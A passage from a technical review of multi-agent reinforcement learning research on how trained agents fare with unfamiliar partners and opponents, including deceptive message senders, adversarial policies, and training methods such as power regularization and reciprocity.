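| Mixed | Useful at moderate conflict on the circle, almost ignored in games with visible reward tables (measured) | Negotiators reach fair splits when they can see each other's proposals (measured) | Agents rely on them more as messages become less informative (inferred) |
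| Opposed | They convey nothing on the circle at 180° (measured) | Agents prepare for harmful actions instead of helpful ones (inferred) | Blue finishes a step later (measured), probably because it waits to see what red has done (inferred) |

The door task is the clearest example of a shift from relying on messages to relying on observations, because blue learned the same task under both kinds of reward. Piazza and colleagues measured the number of steps but did not alter blue's messages and observations separately, so the reason for the extra step against opponents is a plausible inference.

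Results vary most when rewards are mixed, and the degree of conflict is probably not the only reason. On the circle, the receiver observes nothing itself, so even a message from a sender with quite different interests is better than a guess. In Lowe and colleagues' games, both agents see the whole reward table, so they have little use for messages even when their interests partly agree. How much an agent learns to rely on messages therefore depends on what else it can observe and on whether it can expect the sender to be honest.

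## Is the cause opposed interests or an unfamiliar partner?

An opponent usually has different interests from the partners a cooperatively trained agent learned with, and also different habits because it comes from another training run. Either difference could make a frozen policy fail. If unfamiliar habits are the cause, the policy should also perform poorly with an unfamiliar partner that shares its goal.

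One way to separate the explanations is to pair agents trained on shared or opposed rewards with unfamiliar agents whose interests agree or conflict with theirs, and measure how well they perform. The table gives an example of each combination.

| Training reward | Stranger with the same interests | Stranger with conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Card players from separate training runs average 2.5 points together, compared with 24.0 with their own partners | Agents average 4.2 points among uncooperative strangers, compared with 31.0 in their own group |
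| Opposed | Almost no direct evidence | A new opponent that trained to beat one particular agent wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent |

Each result comes from a different task with its own scoring, so only the numbers within a cell are comparable.

### Strangers with the same goal

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build a stack of cards in each of five colours, for at most 25 points. They see each other's cards but not their own, so they depend on hints, which identify every card of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. Hints are limited, so experienced teams give them extra meanings.

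In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 Hanabi agents with the same method, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs, a test called cross-play, and the average fell to 2.52. Hanabi players share one score, so a conflict of interest can't explain the loss of nearly 90% of the points.

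Agents from different runs had developed incompatible conventions. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card". This is already misaligned communication in Piazza and colleagues' sense.

A much simpler game shows how this happens. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1.0 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Players that train together settle on one of the nine, and it doesn't matter which. Players from different training runs would therefore match only about one time in nine. With a stranger, they would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

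The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable in the same way. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, shuffles them separately for each agent during training, so that a convention tied to one colour fails. Other-Play raised the cross-play average from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the score with training partners almost unchanged at 23.93. More than half of the loss therefore came from conventions the agents did not need. When the agents were also trained to predict which of their cards were playable, the cross-play average rose to 22.07.

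Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an ordinary self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so that test greatly overestimated how well it would work with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines this problem by pairing Other-Play agents that also differ in implementation details, such as the type of memory in their networks.

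*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) tested a method that discourages conventions altogether in three-player Hanabi. Its agents scored 20.52 with their own partners and 20.41 in cross-play, while Other-Play agents fell from 23.98 to 17.36. The method therefore almost eliminated the cross-play loss, but its agents scored about 3.5 points less than Other-Play agents with familiar partners. With a bot that imitates other players, the two methods averaged only 13.10 and 12.18, so avoiding conventions of their own was not enough for agents to understand another player's conventions.

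Agents can fail with helpful partners they haven't trained with, even in games without hints. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents by self-play in five kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked. They then paired each agent with a stand-in for a human player, a network trained to imitate recorded human games. The agents did much worse with the stand-in than with copies of themselves.

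Part of this loss occurred because the stand-in was a weaker cook. To find out how much was avoidable, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the stand-in. Together they earned less than a pair of self-play cooks, but far more than a self-play cook paired with the stand-in. Most of the loss therefore came from a poor fit between the two cooks. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the self-play cooks acted as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept colliding with partners who didn't.

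A study with 60 human participants gave similar results. Agents trained with an imitation of human play did significantly better than agents trained by self-play. Carroll and colleagues removed games in which participants deliberately got in the agent's way, so the players in the main results were at least trying to help. Including the removed games made the results noisier but changed little else.

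More recent work still tries to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people play Overcooked with six kinds of agents and reports the best coordination for a method that varies both the partners and the kitchens in training. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains an agent with 16 varied partners and tests it with new ones generated by the same procedure. The agent has not met these test partners, but they are probably more like its training partners than a person would be.

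### Prosocial agents among uncooperative strangers

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built more than 80 tests in which trained agents play a familiar game with unfamiliar players. Using three learning algorithms, they trained some agents on their own reward and others, called prosocial, on the group's average reward. Prosocial agents are therefore trained cooperatively, even in games where the players' interests conflict.

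Two of the games each include a pair of tests that differ mainly in what the strangers do. In both, eight agents walk around collecting tokens for one of two choices. When two agents interact, the tokens they hold determine their rewards. Stag Hunt resembles the earlier choice between a joint plan (stag) and the safe option of working alone (hare). In Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.

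The table shows the average reward per trained agent, averaged here over the three algorithms.

| Game and company | Prosocial agents | Self-interested agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, own training group | 31.0 | 28.7 |
| Stag Hunt, one agent among seven stag hunters | 18.5 | 32.7 |
| Stag Hunt, one agent among seven hare hunters | 4.2 | 25.3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, own training group | 20.5 | 7.2 |
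| Prisoner's Dilemma, six agents and two cooperators | 13.1 | 10.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, six agents and two defectors | 6.4 | 7.2 |

In Stag Hunt, a prosocial agent earned about 12 points less with unfamiliar stag hunters than with its own group, although these strangers made the choice it needed. With hare hunters, it earned another 14 points less. In Prisoner's Dilemma, the average score fell by about 7 points with two cooperating strangers and by a further 7 or so with two defecting ones. In both games, roughly half of the total drop occurred with strangers who cooperated.

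Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. That fits the results with hare hunters and defectors but doesn't explain why the agents also did worse with cooperative strangers. They may have interacted less often with these strangers, which would lower their scores because these games pay out only when two agents interact.

Conflicting interests alone don't explain the other half of the fall either. Defectors are less helpful than cooperators, but they are also less familiar to an agent that trained among cooperators. A hare hunter isn't really an opponent, since it avoids a risk and gains nothing from the other agent's loss. The available reward is also a little lower among hare hunters. Agents that Leibo and colleagues trained specifically for each Stag Hunt test earned 65.9 among stag hunters and 54.4 among hare hunters,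 a difference far too small to account for the fall from 18.5 to 4.2.

The self-interested agents did nearly as well as the prosocial ones in their own Stag Hunt groups, and much better with both kinds of stranger. This is good evidence that a high training score is a poor predictor of how an agent will do with strangers. It is weaker evidence that shared rewards are generally worse. In Clean Up, where someone must clean a river before berries can grow, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a larger version of the collection, again found that prosocial agents did worse overall, but this time they did best in Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma. It changed the training setup and added tests, and either change could explain the reversal.

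Another test shows that hostile strangers do not always lower an agent's score. In one version of the apple-harvesting game, two agents have to work together to guard an orchard. Four prosocial agents earned 3.0 on average when they joined twelve strangers who guarded their side and harvested carefully, and 40.1 when they joined twelve strangers who attacked others and stripped the trees. Agents trained specifically for these tests earned 44.0 and 224.4, respectively, so there was much more to gain among the attackers. But the prosocial agents also earned a larger share of those agents' scores among the attackers, 18% compared with 7%.

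In other tasks, opposed interests clearly matter. Blumenkamp and Prorok's newcomer did not harm its team when it had its own half of the grid to explore, even though it was just as new to the team.

### New opponents for agents that trained to compete

Competitive training does not make an agent safe from new opponents. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied simulated robots that had learned zero-sum games through self-play over at least 680 million time steps. They froze one robot's policy at a time and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while the new one won 86% without standing up. It won by positioning its body so that the runner reacted badly and fell, often without any contact.

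The researchers then replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical position. The runner now won 99% of games against the new blocker, but the normal blocker's win rate against it rose from 47% to 78%. Watching the blocker therefore helped the runner against ordinary opponents but hurt it badly against one that had learned to exploit this. Listening to messages can likewise help an agent with some senders and hurt it with others, though nobody had trained the runner in this experiment to trust anyone.

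Gleave and colleagues also checked whether any unfamiliar behaviour would have worked, by testing opponents that moved at random and opponents that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of the blocking and sumo games, but 30% to 50% of the penalty shootouts. So in most of the games, unfamiliar behaviour alone almost never won, and a successful opponent had to search for behaviour that made the other player fail.

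That does not rule out unfamiliarity as part of the cause. Measurements inside the robots' networks showed that the new opponents produced more unusual activity than random ones did. Opposed interests gave them a reason to look for observations that the robots handled badly, and those observations were mostly ones that self-play had not covered. (A policy at an exact zero-sum equilibrium would have been protected from both, so these policies had not reached one.)

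These opponents had also practised for 20 million steps against the same robot they faced in the test, whereas the unfamiliar partners in Hanabi had never played together. Comparing the two results directly would therefore mix the effect of opposed interests with the effect of practice.

Training the runner against its new opponent cut that opponent's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but a fresh opponent trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first one had originally. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that retraining an agent against the paper's own, stronger opponents makes it substantially more resistant to opponents produced by several training methods. As with the runner, the more demanding test is whether a fresh opponent can beat the retrained agent.

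*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) applied that test to agents trained against a population of opponents. In a game of laser tag, a population of 80 nearly doubled the training an opponent needed before it could win. But it took about 80 times as much computation, and opponents that kept training eventually won on average.

Czempin and Gleave's other game, Simple Push, is more directly relevant to the predators' failure. A defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out by watching the defender move. Their rewards are exactly opposed. In the basic game, the researchers couldn't train an opponent that did better than an ordinary self-play agent. They then let each agent send one symbol per step to the other. The symbols had no effect on movement or reward, so the best policy was to ignore them.

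New opponents could beat the frozen agents when there were 50 or more possible symbols, but not when there were fewer than 25. With 50 symbols, an opponent playing the defender averaged almost twice the return of a normal self-play defender. The opponent could use the channel to confuse the aggressor even though the aggressor had never had a partner whose messages were worth trusting.

A likely reason is that training does little to make a network suppress every useless input completely. With more symbols, each one also appears less often in training, so more of the aggressor's possible reactions remain uncorrected. The comparison covered few vocabulary sizes, and training became less stable as the vocabulary grew, so the exact threshold may not apply elsewhere. Even so, the result shows that an opponent's success through a message channel does not prove that the victim had learned to trust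 it. Czempin and Gleave expect cooperatively trained agents to be even easier to exploit, because they may have learned to cooperate in exploitable ways, but the study didn't train any for comparison.

An agent that trains against only one changing opponent can lose the ability to beat even a very weak one. In *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026, a different Singh from the predator-prey work), two agents paint squares on a 10×10 grid, and the one with more squares after 250 steps wins. After 8,000 training games, one agent won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000, it won only 21.6%, although it was still winning about half of its games against its training opponent.

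A random player would win about half its games against another random player, so continued training had made the agent worse than random. Singh calls this competitive overfitting. The two agents had adapted so closely to each other that neither played well against anyone else, and because they changed together, their win rates against each other did not reveal the problem. The random player did not try to exploit the agent, so unfamiliarity alone seems to have been enough. However, the collapse comes from a single training run. By contrast, Gleave and colleagues' robots beat random opponents almost every time in most games.

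Singh then replaced the opponent with a random player in 20% of training games. Across ten runs, the agents' win rate against a random player averaged 77.1%, ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. This is a clear improvement, but the agents had trained against the same kind of random player, so the test doesn't show whether they would also do better against other unfamiliar opponents.

An agent can also have weaknesses that appear without a specially trained opponent. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) looked for them in TiZero, a policy for a football video game, by varying the situation on the pitch and keeping the cases where TiZero fell furthest short of another policy. One of these cases involved the offside rule.

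### A helpful stranger after competitive training

There is very little evidence on what happens when an agent trained only against opponents meets an unfamiliar cooperative partner. The agent might just miss an opportunity. If blue had learned in the door task to wait to see what red did, it would probably still wait with a helpful red agent, finish at step 3 and earn 1/2 instead of 1. That is a much milder failure than the predators' 0.0, but it is a calculation, not a test result.

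The closest published test may be King of the Hill, a game from Leibo and colleagues in which two teams of four fight for control of an area. The game is zero-sum between teams, but every member of a team gets the same reward. In three of the tests, a trained agent plays with three unfamiliar teammates against four unfamiliar opponents, all seven drawn from the same source. If another agent from that source took the trained agent's place, the teams would be equally strong and the average score would be about zero.

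| Unfamiliar teammates | Trained agent joins | Random player joins |
|---|---|---|
| Stay near the hill | −55 | −604 |
| Reward in training for removing opponents, first algorithm | 402 | −145 |
| Reward in training for removing opponents, second algorithm | −39 | −653 |

The trained agents in the table learned with V-MPO, the most successful of the three algorithms in this game. In two tests they were almost as useful as the teammates they replaced, and in the third they were much more useful. Agents trained with the other two algorithms did only slightly better than random players in the tests where V-MPO agents scored −55 and −39, probably because they had not learned the game well.

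This shows that an agent trained in a zero-sum contest can still work with strangers. But this agent had also practised cooperating with teammates throughout its training, so the result is weak evidence about an agent like the runner, which had only ever faced an opponent.

The self-interested agents in Stag Hunt offer another partial comparison. Among unfamiliar but helpful stag hunters, they earned 32.7 points, slightly more than in their own groups but only about half of the 65.9 that an agent earned after training for that test. However, their training reward was selfish and gave them no incentive to make others fail.

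### An experiment to separate the causes

A clean experiment would vary the newcomers' interests while keeping them equally unfamiliar to the team. Researchers could train several teams on a shared reward, freeze them, and then train newcomers that each replace one member of a team. All newcomers would have the same type of network, amount of training and access to the message channel. They would differ only in the weight they put on the team's reward, for example 1 for a helper, 0 for a self-interested newcomer and −1 for a spiteful one.

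The experiment should also control for practice. Some newcomers should train with the frozen team they will meet in the test, and others only with different teams. Otherwise the experiment could compare an opponent that had trained against the team with a helper that had never met it. Comparing Gleave and colleagues' results with the Hanabi results has this problem.

For each newcomer, the researchers would also train a new team with it to find out how much reward is attainable when it is present. This would show whether the original team scored poorly because it responded badly or because the newcomer made the task harder. Carroll and colleagues made this kind of comparison by training an agent directly with their human stand-in. Repeating every test with the newcomer's messages turned off would show how much of any damage those messages caused.

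If a cooperatively trained team did as badly with unfamiliar helpers as with unfamiliar opponents, relative to what was attainable in each case, its main problem would be a lack of varied training partners. If it worked well with helpers but failed against opponents that had practised just as much, opposed interests would be the better explanation. Testing the same newcomers with teams trained under opposed rewards, a combination with little existing evidence, would then show whether competitive training makes agents worse at accepting help.

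Even this design could not make opponents and helpers equally unfamiliar in every respect. An opponent benefits from steering the team into situations the team has never seen, so forcing the opponent to behave like a normal partner would remove part of the effect under study. The newcomers should therefore have equal training histories but remain free to behave differently. The researchers could measure how unusual the activity in the team's networks becomes, as Gleave and colleagues did with their robots. If a newcomer does great damage while that activity stays normal, for instance by sending a familiar message at the wrong moment, misplaced trust is the more likely cause.

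## Can training produce a policy that works with partners and against opponents?

Whether a newcomer's interests or its unfamiliar habits do more of the damage, designers want the same remedy: a policy that earns well with partners and keeps a decent minimum when another agent turns against it. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this wish into three requirements for an agent that plays the same two-player game over and over:

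- Against a chosen class of opponents, it should earn nearly as much per round as the best possible response to them.
- With a copy of itself, it should earn nearly as much as in a good equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.
- Against any opponent at all, it should earn nearly the maximin value, which is the most that any policy can guarantee.

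They call these targeted optimality, compatibility and safety. "Nearly" means within a margin ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of rounds that must not grow too fast as ε and δ shrink.

An older requirement was only that agents converge, meaning that they settle on a fixed policy. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* points out that compatibility is a stricter requirement, since two agents can converge to an outcome that is bad for both.

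### Why repeated play makes it easier

In the earlier example of the joint plan, an agent earns 10 if both agents join, 0 if it joins alone and 6 if it works alone. An agent that plays only once and joins with probability p earns 6 + 4p with a reliable partner but can guarantee only 6 − 6p. Each point it gains with a reliable partner therefore lowers its guarantee by 1.5 points.

Over T rounds, the agent can do much better. Suppose it joins until the other agent first stays away, and from then on it works alone. With a reliable partner, it gets 10 every round. With anyone else, it gets 0 in at most one round and at least 6 in every other, for a total of at least 6T − 6. Over 100 rounds, that is an average of at least 5.94, close to the 6 guaranteed by always working alone.

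The agent doesn't need to know the other player's interests in advance, because it can learn them from the other player's behaviour after one bad round. This works only if the agent can recover from that round. In Li and Dennis's explosive kitchen, a single betrayal loses the agent 100,000 points, which no realistic number of soups would make up for. The agent must also notice the betrayal, which is harder if a lie looks like an honest mistake.

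Tit-for-tat is a milder version of the same idea. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Powers and Shoham use, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Two tit-for-tat players get 3 each per round, although the only equilibrium of a single round gives them 1 each.

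Tit-for-tat is also safe in this game. It can lose one point relative to the guaranteed 1 when the other player defects, but it then defects until the other player cooperates again, and it scores 4 in that round. Its total therefore never falls more than one point below the guarantee, whatever the other player does.

But tit-for-tat fails the first criterion if the chosen class includes players that always cooperate. It earns 3 per round with them, while constant defection would earn 4. The three criteria depend only on the agent's own reward, so an agent that meets all of them would exploit these players. A designer who also cares about the partner has to leave such players out of the chosen class or change the agent's reward.

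Powers and Shoham built an algorithm that provably meets all three criteria when the chosen class consists of stationary opponents, which choose every move with the same probabilities regardless of what has happened. The algorithm first plays the strategy that would bring it the highest reward if the other player adapted to it. If the other player proves to be stationary, the algorithm switches to the best response. Otherwise, it keeps its first strategy if the rewards have been high, and responds to the other player's recent moves if not. Whenever its average reward drops below the maximin value, it plays the maximin strategy for a while.

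In a tournament with 200,000 rounds per game, the algorithm earned more than its competitors against every type of opponent except itself. A player that stuck to the algorithm's opening strategy throughout did better against it than a copy did, because the algorithm always gives in to such a player. Powers and Shoham's algorithm came a close second when they compared how much each algorithm earned with a copy of itself. Opponents that learn aren't stationary, though, so the proof guarantees only safety against them.

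The algorithm changes its behaviour during play, and a frozen network can do this only if its memory keeps track of what the others have done. It also needs enough time to observe them. In the cooperative version of Red-Door-Blue-Door, the game ends at step 2, right after a single message, so the blue agent has to commit before it has seen red do anything. In such a short encounter, the designer has to decide beforehand how much the agent should depend on others.

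### Putting a price on dependence

Li and Dennis make that decision with a single number, λ. Their agents maximise

task return − λ · (power that others hold over the agent, summed over all steps)

where power is the expected loss if another agent took its most harmful action for one step. In the joint plan game, joining is worth 10 − 10λ and working alone is worth 6, so the agent should work alone once λ exceeds 0.4. In the earlier left-or-right game, where a receiver can follow a message or its own cue, following the message is worth 1 − λ and the cue 0.84, so the receiver should stop trusting messages at λ = 0.16.

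That is also the rate of lying at which trust stopped being worthwhile. The two numbers agree because, as Li and Dennis prove, maximising the penalised return is equivalent to maximising ordinary return in a game where an adversary may take control of another agent for one step. In a one-step game, the probability of such a takeover is exactly λ. A designer who sets λ is therefore in effect estimating how often partners will turn hostile.

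The agents were trained in two ways. At each step, Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR) replaces another agent's action, with probability λ, with one chosen by an adversary that has learned to do the most harm. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) leaves the actions in the game unchanged and adjusts the reward instead. At every step, it uses a simulator to compare the outcome of the other agent's usual action with the outcome of the adversary's, and subtracts λ times the difference from the reward.

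The table shows what happened in the two kitchens, where two cooks can use a shared pot or safer private ones.

| Kitchen | Training | Reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, λ = 0.25 | Shared reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| | SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| | PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive, λ = 0.0001 | Shared reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
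| | SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In the ordinary kitchen, both methods cut power by more than half and reduced the reward by about a tenth. In the explosive kitchen, PRIM nearly eliminated the danger with a similar loss of reward, while SBPR left the total about as high as before. With λ at 0.0001 and 105 steps per game, the cooks encounter a harmful action under SBPR in only about one game in 95, which gives them too few examples to learn from. PRIM includes the harmful action at every step with a small weight. But it needs a simulator that can return to any state and try a different action, which a team of physical robots wouldn't have.

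Li and Dennis measured how much damage one harmful step could do, but they didn't test the trained cooks with a partner that stayed hostile for a whole game.

### How CPR adds messages to the penalty

Communicative power regularization (CPR), from Piazza and colleagues, extends the penalty to what agents tell each other. It measures agent j's power over agent i by how much i's expected return would drop if j sent an adversarial message and took its most harmful action, instead of communicating and acting as usual. The training objective subtracts λ times this drop. If there are several other agents, CPR penalises only the largest of their powers over i, whereas Li and Dennis use the average.

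The implementation is simpler than the definition. Piazza and colleagues train the agent on

r + λ · r_adv

where r is its reward for the current step and r_adv is the reward it would get if the other agent sent an adversarial message and took an adversarial action. At first sight this adds something where the definition subtracts. But a penalty of weight w on the difference between the two rewards gives

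r − w·(r − r_adv) = (1 − w)·r + w·r_adv

Dividing the implemented reward by 1 + λ gives the same expression with w = λ/(1 + λ), and dividing every reward by a constant doesn't change which policy is best. The implementation is therefore equivalent to a penalty with a weight somewhat smaller than λ. The values of λ were 0.25 for the predators, 0.3 for grid coverage and 0.75 for the door task, which correspond to weights of 0.20, 0.23 and 0.43.

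A bigger difference is that the definition compares returns over the rest of the game, while the implementation compares rewards for a single step. A false report that sends a predator to the wrong side of the grid usually doesn't change its reward at that step, because it loses 0.05 whichever way it walks, and the harm comes several steps later. The formula also uses the same symbol for the agent's own action in both terms, although a message can affect the reward only by changing that action. The agent presumably chooses its action again after receiving the adversarial message, but Piazza and colleagues don't explain this step, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess.

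Piazza and colleagues call CPR a form of adversarial training, which means training agents against hostile behaviour. The equivalence that Li and Dennis proved supports that description. The main difference is that agents in the usual form of adversarial training face an opponent for whole games, whereas CPR limits the hostile behaviour to one step with a fixed weight and keeps the rest of the game cooperative. This should preserve more of the agent's cooperative skill, but it gives the agent little practice against an opponent that keeps lying.

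To show that CPR improves on plain adversarial training, researchers would need to compare it with a team that receives hostile messages equally often in ordinary training games. Only the door task comes close to such a comparison. Blue earned 0.497 against adversarial messages after training with CPR and 0.499 after training against the opponents it would face, so CPR only matched adversarial training there.

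### What CPR gained and what it cost

The predators trained with CPR succeeded in every game in training, in cooperative tests with the channel closed, and in competitive tests with it open. Without CPR, the success rate was 0.84 in the cooperative tests and 0.0 in the competitive tests. But a lone predator can always reach the prey within the time limit, so the CPR team may simply have learned to search independently. Success rates also don't measure how long the search took, so they wouldn't show whether searching independently made the predators slower.

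Grid coverage gives a more detailed picture, since the score counts every square the cooperators reach.

| Adversaries | Cooperators | Cooperators' score with CPR | Score per cooperator | Gain over training without CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 257.74 ± 45.93 | 51.5 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 204.92 ± 59.84 | 51.2 | 119% |
| 3 | 3 | 188.85 ± 88.50 | 63.0 | 463% |

An equal share for each of the six agents would be about 56 squares, so the CPR cooperators were never far below it. With three adversaries, they averaged more than that, although the spread of 88.50 means some games went badly. The 463% gain is less impressive than it sounds because it compares CPR with a team that had almost completely failed.

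The advantage held when Piazza and colleagues ran the same policies in teams of 36 without retraining. The cooperators scored 273.94 with 12 adversaries, about twice as much as without CPR, and 232.66 with 18, about four times as much. With six adversaries the gain was only 3%, because six did little harm even to the team without CPR.

It is unclear whether the adversaries had trained against the CPR team or only against the ordinary one. If they had learned to mislead only the ordinary team, their deception may not have worked as well on a team that behaved differently, and the results would then overstate how robust CPR is. Gleave and colleagues' robot runner learned to resist one opponent, then lost to a new one trained against it. New adversaries trained against the frozen CPR team would be a much harder test.

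An agent could avoid the penalty by ignoring all messages, so Piazza and colleagues tested whether CPR agents still used them. They ran five agents on the coverage task for 100 games with the channel on and again with it off. The agents covered squares faster and ended with a higher score when they could communicate. The gap may exaggerate how useful the messages were, because a closed channel is an unfamiliar input.

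The door task suggests a different answer. Blue can open red's door itself at step 2 and its own at step 3, earning 1/2 no matter what red does. This is like working alone in the joint plan game. During CPR training the messenger was right every time, yet blue still took three steps, so it evidently didn't use the message to finish sooner. On the grid, an agent can rely on messages a little, for example to choose between two equally promising directions, but blue's choice is all or nothing because it either opens its own door immediately or doesn't.

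Under Piazza and colleagues' own reward formula, blue's caution loses it more than half of what it could earn with a partner. They report a reward of 0.464 for CPR in the cooperative setting, compared with 1.000 for ordinary cooperative training, yet they describe the strategy as slightly more cautious.

Red's reward in that row is also inconsistent with a cooperative game. It is listed as −0.464, but red should receive the same reward as blue, as it does in the row for ordinary training. Either the sign is a mistake or the number comes from games against an opponent. If it comes from games against an opponent, CPR's reward with a partner in this task is unknown. But Piazza and colleagues describe the three-step strategy as the cooperative one, and a three-step game can't give a reward above 1/2, so CPR probably does lower the reward with a partner.

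Blue can earn 1.000 only by trusting red, which exposes it if red is an opponent that may lie. No choice of λ could remove this tradeoff, because a larger λ would only make blue trust red less. Piazza and colleagues suggest letting λ adapt, which could help if the agent had some evidence on which to base the change.

CPR also depends on having another acceptable way to do the task. A predator can search alone, and blue can open both doors. If the task were to lift an object too heavy for one robot, reducing the others' power would mean not lifting it.

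### Training with many kinds of co-player

An agent can escape this trade-off if it starts out willing to cooperate and adjusts to what the others do. It can learn to adjust only if it trains with agents that call for different responses. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, warns that any defection would be unfamiliar to agents trained purely on cooperation.

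The simplest remedy is to vary the other players. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained self-interested agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players scored 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected, while a lone defector scored 2 and the other player −1. An agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program. The program had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of player it faced.

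The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other. Agents that trained only with other learners ended up defecting, and so did agents that received a label identifying the other player, even though the label gave them more information. Weis and colleagues trace the cooperation to the agents' ability to work out whom they are playing from the other player's moves, which the label made unnecessary.

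They studied the process in three stages. Agents that trained only against the random programs learned to recognise the other player's strategy within a game and move towards the best response. The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which means making cooperation the frozen agent's best response while keeping the larger share of the reward. Finally, when two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

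The third stage was unstable with A2C, a standard learning algorithm. The agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later collapsed into mutual defection.

The second stage matters most for a frozen policy, since the agent's ability to adapt was what made it exploitable. With A2C, the newcomer earned about 1.25 per round, which is more than mutual cooperation yields and, under these payoffs, leaves at most 0.5 for the frozen agent. That agent had trained only against the random programs. Agents trained on the full mixture might resist exploitation better, but Weis and colleagues did not test them this way.

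### Uncertain friends

Baker varies how much each agent's reward depends on the others' rewards, rather than adding players with different strategies. At the start of each training game, his method randomly divides the agents into groups. Within a group, each agent's reward becomes a random mixture of its own reward and the others', so its interests fall at a random point between selfish and shared. Each agent sees the weights in this mixture only with random noise added, and is also given the noise level. When the noise is high, an agent can't tell from the weights whether another player shares its interests, so it has to rely on the other's behavior.

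Baker tested the agents in an ordinary ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with the shared rewards and noise removed. Agents trained with purely selfish rewards always defected. Agents trained with uncertain preferences mostly cooperated with each other, and they defected more often against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

How the agents shared rewards clearly affected whether they learned to reciprocate. In one comparison, Baker replaced the varied weights with "hard" teams, whose members share their reward almost equally, as in ordinary cooperative training. With hard teams and no uncertainty, reciprocity never emerged, even though an agent only had to defect one more time against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator to count as reciprocating.

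Agents also learned to judge others by reputation. Three agents took turns playing in pairs while the one left out watched. When an agent first played another it had only watched, it usually defected against a constant defector and cooperated with a constant cooperator. Keeping track of a longer history worked less well. Agents learned to prefer an old partner over a known defector only when training often included earlier versions of the policies, and even then they were far from consistent.

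In a more complex survival game, three agents competed for food that could support only two. Selfish agents died about equally often. With uncertain preferences, a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in a game, which suggests that the other two had formed an alliance. Agents trained in fixed teams of two and one controlled the food more reliably. Baker's method also needed millions of games to reach this result.

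The main experiments used no negative weights, so the agents met others that were indifferent to them but never one that was rewarded for hurting them. Baker later added a brief note that negative weights had made reputations emerge much more reliably, but gave no results. He tested reciprocity only against fixed strategies such as constant defection. A newcomer trained against one of these agents might be able to exploit its reciprocity, as happened to the adaptive agent of Weis and colleagues.

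### Switching between cooperation and punishment

A designer can also build the reaction into the agent instead of waiting for it to emerge. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, give an agent two policies and a rule for switching between them. Both policies start from Q(s, a, b), the agent's estimate of its return in state s if it takes action a and the other agent takes action b. The agent also learns to predict the other's response b̂ to each of its own actions. The cooperative policy then maximises

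Q(s, a, b) + α · Q(s, b̂, a)

The second term swaps the two actions, so it estimates what the situation would be worth to the agent in the other agent's place. The agent uses this as a stand-in for the other's return, which it can't observe. The defecting policy subtracts this term instead of adding it, so the same estimate can produce an altruistic policy or a spiteful one, depending on the sign.

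The agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each step, it calculates how much worse off it is than if the other player had cooperated, and adds the shortfall to a running total that can't fall below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for K steps, resets the total and goes back to cooperating.

Morri and colleagues tested the agent with a partner that learned to maximise only its own reward using PPO, a standard algorithm. The two played repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. The last three columns give the combined reward of both players.

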